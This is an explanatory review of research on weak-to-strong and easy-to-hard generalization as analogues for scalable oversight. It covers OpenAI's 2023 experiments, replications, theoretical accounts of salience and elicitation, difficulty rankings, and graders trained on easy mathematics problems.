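# Weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalization: the research that followed OpenAI's December 2023 paper

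## The December 2023 experiment, its explanation and its repetition on open models

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable AI model to outperform the less capable model that labelled its training data. Researchers at OpenAI named and measured the effect in December 2023. Nobody could directly study how people might supervise AI systems that know more than they do, so the researchers used a weak model supervising a stronger one as a small-scale stand-in.

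The problem comes from how developers turn a language model into an assistant. They first pretrain the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then use human judgement to shape its behaviour. In the standard method of the time, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model (a reward model) to predict which answer people prefer. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works only as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones. If an assistant writes a million lines of intricate code, no reviewer can reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Reviewers will still give ratings, but some will be wrong, and the errors will tend to be most common where the work is hardest to judge.

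Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Methods that share the name mostly try to strengthen the supervisor, for instance by having models criticise one another's answers. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, instead left the supervisor weak and studied how well a strong model could learn from its flawed labels.

### A small model in the human's place

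Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and a pretraining dataset but span seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. A "GPT-2-level" model in their paper is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. For each task they did the following.

1. They took a dataset with known correct answers, the ground truth, and split it in half. They fine-tuned a small model on the first half, meaning that they gave the pretrained model some further training on examples of the task. This model is the weak teacher.
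2. They ran the teacher on the second half and kept its predictions, mistakes included.
3. They fine-tuned a large model, the strong student, on the second half with the teacher's predictions as labels. The student never saw a correct answer except where the teacher happened to be right.
4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with the labels.

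They then scored all three models against ground truth on fresh test examples and computed the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points between teacher and ceiling, so PGR is 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means that it matches the ceiling despite the flawed labels. PGR measures the share of the gap closed, whatever the gap's size, so scores of 90%, 92% and 94% also give 0.5. The experimenters could compute the ceiling only because they had the correct answers, so nobody could calculate a PGR for a task that no human can grade.

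### Results on language, chess and reward modelling

Burns and colleagues got their best results on 22 public language datasets, covering topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions. Students outperformed their teachers in almost every pairing. PGR was above 20% even when the teacher was very weak and the student had many orders of magnitude more compute, and it was often above 50% for the largest students.

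Results were more mixed on chess puzzles, where the models had to find the best first move. PGR was close to zero with the smallest teachers but could exceed 40% when the teacher was only somewhat smaller than the student. For a given teacher, PGR fell as the student grew, which is a bad sign for supervising ever stronger models. Some strong students with very weak teachers did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

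Results were poor on reward modelling, where the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers a human rater had preferred. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and PGR almost never passed 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size. Reward modelling is the closest of the three tasks to real alignment work, since human judgement enters an assistant's training through the reward model.

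Burns and colleagues found a different partial remedy for each task. In chess it helped to go by small steps: a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels data for the next. In reward modelling, PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points when they first trained the student to predict the text of the candidate answers, with the human preferences removed. On the language tasks the remedy was an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

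$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between a prediction and a target. The student gives probability $f(x)$ that the answer to question $x$ is "yes", the teacher gives $f_w(x)$, and $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1. The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, and the second rewards confidence. Together they are equivalent to training on a weighted average of the teacher's probability and the student's rounded prediction. Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student's prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the value for the largest students, the target is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so training pushes the student further towards the answer it already favoured.

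With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this term raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), the announcement that accompanied the paper, placed the resulting GPT-4 student's performance between that of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For smaller students, however, this one-line change did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The rounding also relied on knowing that half of the correct answers were "yes", which is practical only for classification with a few categories. The method did not work on the ChatGPT preference data.

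### Two admitted differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their setup may be easier than the problem it imitates. The first is that future models may find it easier to imitate their supervisors. A model that has read a vast amount of human writing will probably be very good at predicting what a human rater would say, mistakes included, and if developers train it on human labels, it may simply learn to output those predictions. The student models in the 2023 experiment had no comparable practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models.

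The second difference is that the pretraining data may already have contained examples of the tested abilities. Simple science questions are common on the internet, along with their answers. A model that learns to answer such questions from a bad teacher may be relying on the many good answers it saw in pretraining. There would be no such examples of superhuman skill, so it might be much harder to bring out.

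Burns and colleagues offered one experiment as evidence against this second worry. They used AlexNet, an old image classifier, to label photographs for two vision models whose pretraining had involved no category labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the better of the two students was right 64.2% of the time. That student's ceiling was 74.9%, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. So the effect can occur without labelled examples in pretraining. But people are good at sorting photographs into categories, and the experiment doesn't show what happens with skills that no human has.

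### Why a student can beat its teacher

It is odd that this works, because the student is trained to match the teacher's labels. A student that matched them perfectly would repeat every mistake and score a PGR of zero, so any gain over the teacher comes from the student's failure to match them fully.

Burns and colleagues explained this by salience. A concept is salient when a model already represents it so strongly that the model needs little training to use it. A large pretrained model plausibly represents whether a film review is favourable, but it is much less likely to represent the odd pattern of reviews that a particular small model misreads. When fine-tuning rewards agreement with the teacher, the student improves fastest by using the concept it already has. On this account, the student acquired the skill in pretraining and the teacher's labels only bring it out, which researchers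 call elicitation. EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, restated the idea in Bayesian terms: the labels are better evidence for "copy the teacher" than for "give the right answer", but the student starts with a much higher prior on the right answer.

Several of the original measurements fit this explanation. Larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues also tested how easily a linear probe, a very simple classifier, could read the right answer from the student's internal activations. Before the student was fine-tuned, a probe trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning on the teacher's flawed labels made the right answer easier to read, and the same kind of probe then reached 78%, close to the 82% achieved by fine-tuning the whole model on correct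 labels.

But students also pick up their teachers' mistakes. When the gap between teacher and student was large, test accuracy often rose at first and then fell, sometimes before the student had gone through the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added 15 points of PGR, but finding that moment requires ground-truth labels.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) later provided more direct evidence for the role of pretraining in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used hundreds of snapshots saved during the pretraining of two open models, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, each as a separate student. The earliest snapshots did not beat their teachers. The effect appeared later in pretraining, grew and then levelled off. It also correlated with how well a linear probe could read the concept from the snapshot, with an $R^2$ of about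 0.90 in one case. The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, and weaker than the timing of the effect, because the students in these runs were themselves a single linear layer on top of a frozen model.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) worked out when a task's salience to the student should be enough for the student to outperform its teacher. It separated correction, where the student gives the right answer on examples that the teacher labelled wrongly, from extension, where the student does well on examples that the teacher did not label. Both depend on neighbours, meaning examples that say nearly the same thing, such as paraphrases. Correction requires that wrongly labelled examples have many correctly labelled neighbours, and extension requires the same of unlabelled examples. In both cases, the student must also usually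 give neighbours the same answer.

The teacher in their test case was a crude rule for labelling film reviews. It marks a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse, and otherwise gives no label. The rule wrongly marks "a horrible, gripping villain, the best thriller of the year" negative, but it correctly marks "an incredible, gripping villain, the best thriller of the year" positive. If a student represents these two reviews almost identically and labels the first negative, it will tend to get the second wrong too. When most such neighbours have correct labels, the easiest way for the student to fit the data is to override the rule and label the first review positive. For the same reason, it will tend to label "a terrifying, gripping villain, the best thriller of the year" positive, although the rule gives that review no label.

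A student that only counts words has no such constraint. It can put all its weight on the two key words, reproduce the rule exactly and gain nothing. So Lang and colleagues used a simple classifier on top of a pretrained representation of sentence meaning, and measured how it did on real reviews:

| Reviews | Rule's error | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, labelled by the rule | 11% | 4% |
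| Positive, labelled by the rule | 33% | 35% |
| Negative, not labelled | no label | 16% |
| Positive, not labelled | no label | 29% |

Extension worked for both positive and negative reviews, with accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, but correction worked only for the negative ones. This was consistent with the theory, because the measured neighbour structure was weaker among the positive reviews and the bound Lang and colleagues computed for them did not guarantee any improvement on the rule.

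Later theoretical work clarified the limits. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that the student's possible gain is capped by how far it disagrees with its teacher, and training reduces that disagreement. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, showed for linear regression that a student need not be stronger than its teacher to outperform it, provided that it trains on enough teacher-labelled examples to learn from but not so many that it inherits the teacher's errors. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved the salience account for a simplified two-layer network, in which weak labels bring out a feature that pretraining had only roughly located.

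*Weak-To-Strong Generalization* (2025), an essay on the forum LessWrong, compares the student to someone who learns from a textbook full of typos. The typos follow no rule that the reader would consider, so the reader learns roughly what the corrected book would have taught. The essay adds that a strong enough student with enough data could learn the typos as well, so the effect should fade as the gap between teacher and student keeps growing.

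### EleutherAI's repetition on open models

OpenAI released code with the paper and announced $10 million in grants for outside research on aligning superhuman AI. It did not release the GPT-4 models, so outsiders had to repeat the experiment on other models. EleutherAI used Qwen1.5 0.5B, with half a billion parameters, as the teacher and Llama 3 8B, with eight billion, as the student. It ran the procedure on 25 datasets, most of them from the original paper. On four, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to recover. On the other 21, the student outperformed the teacher.

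So the basic effect does not depend on anything specific to OpenAI's models, but attempts to strengthen it mostly failed. EleutherAI had the student relabel its own training data, trained a fresh copy on the new labels, and then repeated the process, without consistent benefit. It also did not help to train only on examples where the student was unsure, to replace the teacher's labels with those of a simple probe on the student's activations, or to drop the tenth of the data where such a probe disagreed most with the teacher.

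The confidence term, the only candidate left, beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but by small and uneven margins. If the term had no typical effect, results at least this favourable would still occur 13.5% of the time by one statistical test and 7.9% by another, so neither result is significant at the usual 5% level. These findings are compatible with the jump from 25% to 80%, which Burns and colleagues saw with a far larger gap between teacher and student. EleutherAI estimated that its own pair of models was in a range where the term made little difference in the original experiments too.

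EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, but the modifications may also have failed because they were the wrong ones. Its other conclusion, that nobody can assume in advance that a given student has generalized in the desired direction, is firmer, because results varied a great deal between datasets and, in the original paper, between kinds of task. Someone therefore has to check each student, which requires a signal more reliable than the human labels that were the original problem.

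Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved a version of this point for students that learn by linear methods. They constructed two situations with the same inputs, teachers and resulting students, but different correct answers. The student is better than its teacher in one situation and worse in the other. No amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two situations, but some correct labels can, and the number needed may be modest. Knowing the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because a student filters out some of the teacher's errors and inherits others in full. In one of their examples, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

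### Correct labels, but only on easy problems

Weak-to-strong experiments imitate a supervisor who can't reliably judge hard problems by training the student on labels that contain errors. In an appendix, Burns and colleagues explored another way to imitate such a supervisor, easy-to-hard generalization, which Hase and colleagues and Sun and colleagues went on to study in 2024. In this setup every label is correct, but the labels cover only easy problems, and the question is how well the model does on hard ones. The student can't pick up the supervisor's mistakes, as it might in the weak-to-strong setup, but nothing in its training data shows how to handle a hard problem. In the first experiments, large models trained only on easy examples often did well on several language tasks, although harder examples generally helped. In chess, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles with Elo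 difficulty ratings below a cutoff, trying cutoffs between 800 and 1300. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on puzzles rated 2000 or more they did about as well as with no fine-tuning, or slightly worse.

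## Training on easy questions and testing on hard ones

In their easy-to-hard tests on language tasks, Burns and colleagues used a model to decide which examples were hard. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used open models in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* and mostly judged difficulty by human standards.

They used four sets of questions:

- ARC has multiple-choice science questions for US school grades 3 to 8.
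- MMLU is a large multiple-choice exam, from which they took high-school and college questions in mathematics, computer science and the natural sciences.
- StrategyQA has yes-or-no trivia that requires combining several facts.
- GSM8k has grade-school mathematics word problems with no answer options to choose from.

Six of the paper's seven measures of hardness reflect human notions of difficulty: school grade, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh is how badly a few smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters, predict the right answer. The hardest questions by one measure were often not the hardest by another, but by almost every measure the paper's main model, Llama-2-70b, was less accurate on harder questions.

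Hase and colleagues taught the model in three ways. They put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations, and they fine-tuned the model with QLoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. The classifier and the fine-tuning usually had 160 training examples, because there were few hard questions and most were needed for testing.

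### Measuring from the untrained model

Their measure of success is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{untrained}}{\text{hard} - \text{untrained}}$$

All three terms are the same model's scores on hard test questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard examples, and with no examples. The "untrained" model has been pretrained but not trained for this task. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones, and 0% means that the easy examples did not help.

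PGR instead starts from the weak teacher's score, which can make training look more useful than it was. In the earlier example, scores of 60%, 70% and 80% gave a PGR of 0.5. Suppose the strong model already scored 68% before any training. Most of the student's lead over its teacher then has nothing to do with the teacher's labels. Training added 2 points out of a possible 12, or only about 17% of the gap measured from the untrained model. If the untrained model had scored 72%, training would have made it worse, and PGR would still be 0.5. Hase and colleagues chose their baseline because, in their experiments, the strong model with no training did far better than weaker models that had been trained.

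### Easy examples worked almost as well as hard ones

Llama-2-70b recovered at least 70% of the gap on every dataset when given solved examples in the prompt. The margins in this table are 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points.

| Questions | Easy training examples | Hard test questions | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, by school grade | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| ARC, by expert rating | 1 out of 3 | 3 out of 3 | 98% ± 36 |
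| ARC, by kind of thinking | Levels 1–2 | Levels 4–5 | 100% ± 20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA | 1–2 steps | 4–5 steps | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8k | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

Some of these estimates are very uncertain. The test sets had only 427 hard StrategyQA questions and 333 hard GSM8k problems, and SGR divides one difference in accuracy by another, which magnifies noise when the differences are small. For MMLU and StrategyQA, the benefit of easy examples was not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.079 for both). The ARC results are more certain, but ARC left little room for improvement. With training examples of mixed difficulty, accuracy on the whole dataset rose only from 86% to 92%.

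Fine-tuning again gave SGRs of 70–100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but a weaker result on GSM8k, where hard problems need several more steps than easy ones. However, prompting with easy GSM8k problems worked about as well as prompting with hard ones when the test covered all levels of difficulty, because the easy problems helped more on easy and medium test problems.

Model size made little difference to SGR, which was close to 100% on MMLU for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is more encouraging than the chess results of Burns and colleagues, where PGR fell as the student grew, but the Llama-2 models span only a tenfold range of sizes, which is narrower than the range Burns and colleagues tested.

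The difference in difficulty between training and test questions mattered more. Hase and colleagues tested the model on college questions again, but took the solved examples from ARC. SGR was 74% with 8th-grade questions and 57% with 3rd-grade questions, compared with 97% with high-school questions. Performance fell as the training questions got easier, but even 3rd-grade science questions closed more than half of the supervision gap on college science.

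If easy examples are nearly as useful as hard ones, they may be the better choice when hard examples cost more to label or are mislabeled more often. Hase and colleagues first assumed that a hard example costs twice as much to label, and compared linear classifiers trained on 40 easy examples with classifiers trained on 20 hard ones. The easy examples led to higher accuracy on hard questions more often than not. They then assumed equal numbers of examples but twice as many wrong labels among the hard ones. On MMLU, easy data became the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic, since experts score about 90% on MMLU and at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

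### Elicitation rather than new skill

A model cannot learn college physics from ten questions for schoolchildren. Hase and colleagues concluded that the training examples, whether easy or hard, elicit knowledge the model already has from pretraining. One possibility they raised is that the examples make the model rely on an internal representation of whether a statement is true, which would apply equally to easy and hard statements. They also thought this could explain why earlier studies, with models that had learned much less in pretraining, found easy data less useful.

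A simpler explanation would be that the examples only show the model what an answer should look like. To test this, Hase and colleagues wrote prompts with trivially simple questions in the same format as MMLU and StrategyQA. If only format mattered, all prompts in that format should have worked equally well, but accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples. In one case, hard StrategyQA examples gave Llama-2-70b no benefit on hard questions. This is decent evidence against the format explanation for those two datasets. They did not run the check on GSM8k, where it would have been most interesting because eight worked solutions of mixed difficulty raised accuracy from 5% to 56%. Much of that gain may come from showing the model how to set out a solution.

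Hase and colleagues acknowledged two limits. They could not rule out that the test questions and their answers were in the models' pretraining data, so the models may have been recalling answers to hard questions rather than generalizing from easy ones. They also needed correct answers to score the models, so even the hard questions were ones that people can answer reliably, unlike unsolved scientific problems.

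### Ranking questions by which ones models get wrong

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They argued that human measures of difficulty are a poor guide to what is hard for a language model, and instead ranked questions by how thousands of models performed on them.

They did this with item response theory, a method that testing organizations use to judge exam questions and students together. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, each model $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $\beta_i$, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference:

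$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \beta_i)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit higher and 27% if it is one unit lower. The method estimates both abilities and difficulties by looking for the values that best fit the full record of right and wrong answers. When every model has answered every question, this ranks the questions in the same order as counting how many models got each one right.

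Kordi and colleagues took the answers from a public leaderboard that had evaluated between 4,354 and 5,870 models on each of six datasets. The datasets were ARC, GSM8k, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), competition mathematics from MATH, difficult reasoning tasks from BBH, and MuSR, which asks questions about long stories such as murder mysteries. Using a random quarter of the models produced almost exactly the same difficulty ranking of the questions as using the full set, with rank correlations of at least 0.998.

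These rankings matched human measures of difficulty poorly. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8k. In MATH, the number of steps had a correlation of −0.08, and in MMLU-Pro longer answers went with easier questions (−0.28). A 3rd-grade ARC question about what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving ranked in the hardest tenth of the dataset, while an 8th-grade question about how a dam can harm a river ranked in the easiest tenth.

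Kordi and colleagues then split each dataset into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. They fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. The models improved mostly on bins close to the training bin. On MMLU-Pro, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on neighbouring bins, but its performance fell quickly from the middle of the range onwards. When the training and test bins were further apart, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Training on hard questions also transferred poorly to easy ones on BBH, where models trained on the hardest bins got worse at easy questions. GSM8k was a partial exception, with moderate transfer for the Qwen models but almost none for the Llama models.

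### How far the two results conflict

The two groups agree that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows, and ten bins expose larger gaps than a split into easy, medium and hard. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from how they define hardness. If human measures of difficulty barely correlate with difficulty for models, the "hard" test sets of Hase and colleagues probably contained many questions that were easy for a model. That weakens their result as evidence that models can extend their abilities. The mismatch matters less for scalable oversight, where human difficulty is the relevant kind because people cannot label the hard questions. The definition can't explain all of the disagreement, because SGR also stayed high on the one measure that Hase and colleagues based on models' errors, though that measure used far fewer models and a coarser split.

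The comparisons differ too. SGR divides the gain from easy data by the gain from hard data, while Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the model's original score. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly before training, and 51% after training on either easy or hard examples. SGR would be 100%, but Kordi and colleagues would record a gain of one point and call the transfer limited. Something like this happened on ARC, where training on any one bin barely changed accuracy on the others.

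Fine-tuning also had less ability left to bring out in Kordi and colleagues' models, which developers had already trained to follow instructions and answer questions. Hase and colleagues worked mainly with a model fresh from pretraining. Further fine-tuning can harm models that have already had such training. When Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned on the answers or solutions supplied with MATH, every model got significantly worse, so they had to use correct solutions written by the models themselves instead. Some of the scores below the starting point may therefore reflect damage from fine-tuning rather than a failure to generalize from easy to hard.

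Later work suggests that the training method also affects how well models generalize from easy problems to hard ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simple planning tasks and tested them on more complex ones. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning, which Kordi and colleagues used, improved performance on the complex tasks. The best was a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training reinforces the attempts that succeed.

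Reinforcement learning on easy problems has had mixed results. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 29.0% of level 4 MATH problems after training on levels 1 to 3, but 24.9% after training on all five levels. In *POPE* (2026), however, adding 256 easy problems to 256 hard ones sped up early progress on the hard problems but led to a lower final result than training on the hard problems alone.

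### When truth is not the most salient feature

Hase and colleagues suggested that easy examples might work by making a model rely on its representation of truth. Their question sets did little to make it rely on anything else. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduced datasets in which another feature might be more salient to the model than truth.

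For the easy-to-hard method, the researchers trained a linear classifier on Llama 3.1's activations, using labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to much harder material. They compared it with methods that use no labels. One of these, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the activations along which "yes" and "no" answers to the same question get confident and opposite scores. Another repeatedly puts the model's own guesses into its prompt as if they were solved examples.

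In one experiment, each method had to pick the correct solution to a GSM8k problem from two options. Canavan and colleagues altered one of the two, chosen at random. When they added a character who agreed with the chosen solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. One would expect this if the methods pick up whatever is most salient, since a person's agreement is probably more salient to a language model than exclamation marks are.

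The problem also arose with naturally occurring features. Canavan and colleagues used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. Even with a prompt about accuracy, almost every method's output matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. The only exceptions combined many classifiers found without labels, and they did not have the same success on a dataset of online comments.

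Unbalanced data caused a different problem. Someone looking for malicious code will usually have many harmless examples and few or no malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues had the methods score sequences of computer commands and measured how often a safe sequence scored higher than a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. When at least 99% of the unlabelled training examples were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded 0.75. The imbalance did not affect the easy-to-hard classifier, because it trained only on number comparisons. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion-parameter version.

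To test questions with no definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political value judgements. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and give the political claims middling scores. Some methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, but all of them were about as confident in the political claims, or more confident. According to the group's own summary, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the method that reused the model's guesses marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

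Canavan and colleagues also tried combining many classifiers, and training a single classifier on both the labelled easy examples and the unlabelled hard ones. Both approaches sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all three problems. If people can't judge a task themselves, they might not notice that a classifier is tracking political leaning instead of truth.

They did not test fine-tuning or any weak-to-strong method, so the experiments do not show that those would fail in the same way. Their easy data were also much further from the target than those of Hase and colleagues, who mostly trained on easier questions from the same dataset. A classifier trained on easy political fact-checks might have done better on hard fact-checks than one trained on number comparisons.

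## Using a grader trained on easy mathematics to improve answers to hard problems

Hase et al. and Kordi et al. used easy problems to train the model that answers the questions. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu et al. (2024) also used them to train a grader, a second model that scores the first model's solutions. They reasoned that judging a solution is easier than producing one. If so, a grader trained on easy problems might stay useful on problems that the answering model usually gets wrong, and its scores could replace the missing human labels.

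Sun and colleagues tested this on MATH, whose 12,500 problems come in five levels of difficulty. The models could train on questions, worked solutions and answers from levels 1 to 3, but only on the questions from levels 4 and 5. They set aside 500 problems for validation (comparing versions of a model during training) and another 500 for the final test, with all five levels in each set.

The answering models were the 7-billion and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics. Sun and colleagues ran the experiments with two collections of worked solutions. PRM800K has solutions written by a GPT-4 model, with human labels for each step. MetaMath has better solutions, written by ChatGPT, but no human step labels.

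Fine-tuning on easy solutions alone worked nearly as well as fine-tuning on all levels, in line with what Hase and colleagues found. With MetaMath, the larger model scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels. On the hard test problems, the smaller model did slightly better with easy training data (14.9%) than with all of it (13.7%). Sun and colleagues did not report PGR or SGR because training on all levels was not always an upper bound. The 14.9% score was still low, and they wanted to see whether a grader could raise it.

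### Grading the final answer or each step

Sun and colleagues trained three kinds of grader. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution's final answer is right. Its training data are easy to produce, because a model can write many solutions to a problem with a known answer and a program can check which ones reach it. A process reward model scores every step, so its training data need a label for each step. PRM800K came with human labels. For MetaMath, they used automatic labels from *Math-Shepherd* (2023), where a model continues a solution eight times from a given step, and the step counts as good if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer. The third grader was trained on both kinds of data.

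Sun and colleagues checked the 7-billion-parameter graders on balanced samples, where guessing would be right half the time:

| Grader trained on | Steps judged correctly | Final outcomes judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Steps | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Both | 79.8% | 74.4% |

A hard problem takes more steps than an easy one, but many of the steps are similar, which may be why such a grader carries over to harder problems. It can judge these steps without being able to find the whole solution. Even the outcome grader seems to work partly by judging steps. Although it was trained only on final answers, its verdicts agreed more with the step grader's than with whether the final answer was right.

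### Choosing among many answers

The simplest use of a grader is to have the model answer the same question many times and use the scores to choose among the answers. Without a grader, one can take the most common answer. Weighted voting instead adds up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer, and picks the answer with the highest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\,a_i = a} r(s_i)$$

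Here $s_i$ is the $i$-th solution, $a_i$ is its final answer and $r(s_i)$ is its score. With a step grader, Sun and colleagues multiplied the scores of the steps, so one very doubtful step gives the whole solution a low score.

One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre. The answer is 10 metres, but a model that forgets to convert hours to seconds gets 36. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave 36 and only 99 gave 10, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The grader's scores added up to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so weighted voting picks the right one. The grader only had to give the right solutions a higher score on average, here about 0.24 against 0.08, without rejecting every wrong one.

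The 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on the test set with 1,024 samples per problem and a grader trained on easy problems. Much of the improvement comes from sampling many answers. A model of this size trained only on easy problems scored at most 32.2% with a single answer, and up to 46.0% with a plain majority vote among 256. Sun and colleagues also compared voting with and without the grader at equal numbers of samples. The grader still helped, and it helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. The 7-billion-parameter grader also improved the answers of the larger 34-billion-parameter model. Gains were largest in algebra and precalculus and smallest in counting and probability.

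Choosing the highest-scoring solution worked less well than weighted voting. Sun and colleagues suspected that the grader was too weak for this method, in which one overrated solution is enough to produce a wrong answer.

They used this simpler method in a smaller experiment on code, with 500 problems from a dataset called APPS. The grader was trained only on introductory problems, and for each test problem it picked one of 16 programs written by a 34-billion-parameter model. On the 300 interview-level problems, a randomly chosen program passed all the tests 5.3% of the time, and the grader's choice did so 10.7% of the time. The highest possible score for any grader was 18.3%, the share of problems for which at least one of the 16 programs passed. The grader's choice passed on only three of the 100 competition problems, the hardest group.

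The mathematics results are similarly limited, because on many level 5 problems the model never produced a correct solution for the grader to select, however often it tried. The grader may also have helped more on hard problems partly because a majority vote is already right more often on easy ones, which leaves less room for improvement. Even so, these results are good evidence that the grader could tell better solutions from worse ones at levels on which it had never trained.

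### Reinforcement learning mostly improved the easy problems

Sun and colleagues also used the grader's scores as a reward in reinforcement learning to improve the model's first answer. They mainly used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm. The reward could include a check of the final answer on easy questions, but it came only from the grader on hard ones.

After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on the test set, against 33.0% for the previous best, which had trained on problems from all levels. This is weak evidence that the new method is better, because the 33.0% comes from *Math-Shepherd*, which started from a different model, Mistral-7B, and tested it on all 5,000 original test problems. The difference is also small. On a test of 500 problems, one percentage point is five problems, and the standard error of each score is about two points.

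Comparisons between models that Sun and colleagues trained themselves are more useful. The table gives scores for the 7-billion-parameter models, with one answer per problem.

| Solutions from | Training after fine-tuning on easy problems | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | None | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| PRM800K | PPO, easy questions, known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 27.4% |
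| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, easy-trained grader | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| PRM800K | PPO, all questions, known answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 25.6% |
| MetaMath | None | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| MetaMath | PPO, easy questions, known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, easy-trained grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| MetaMath | PPO, all questions, known answers | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |

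Most of the improvement was on easy problems. The percentages imply that the test had 238 easy and 262 hard problems, so reinforcement learning with the grader helped the model fine-tuned on MetaMath solve 23 more easy problems but only three more hard ones. The model fine-tuned on PRM800K started lower and solved 41 more easy problems and seven more hard ones. Sun and colleagues thought PPO worked so well with PRM800K because fine-tuning on those solutions had left the model weak.

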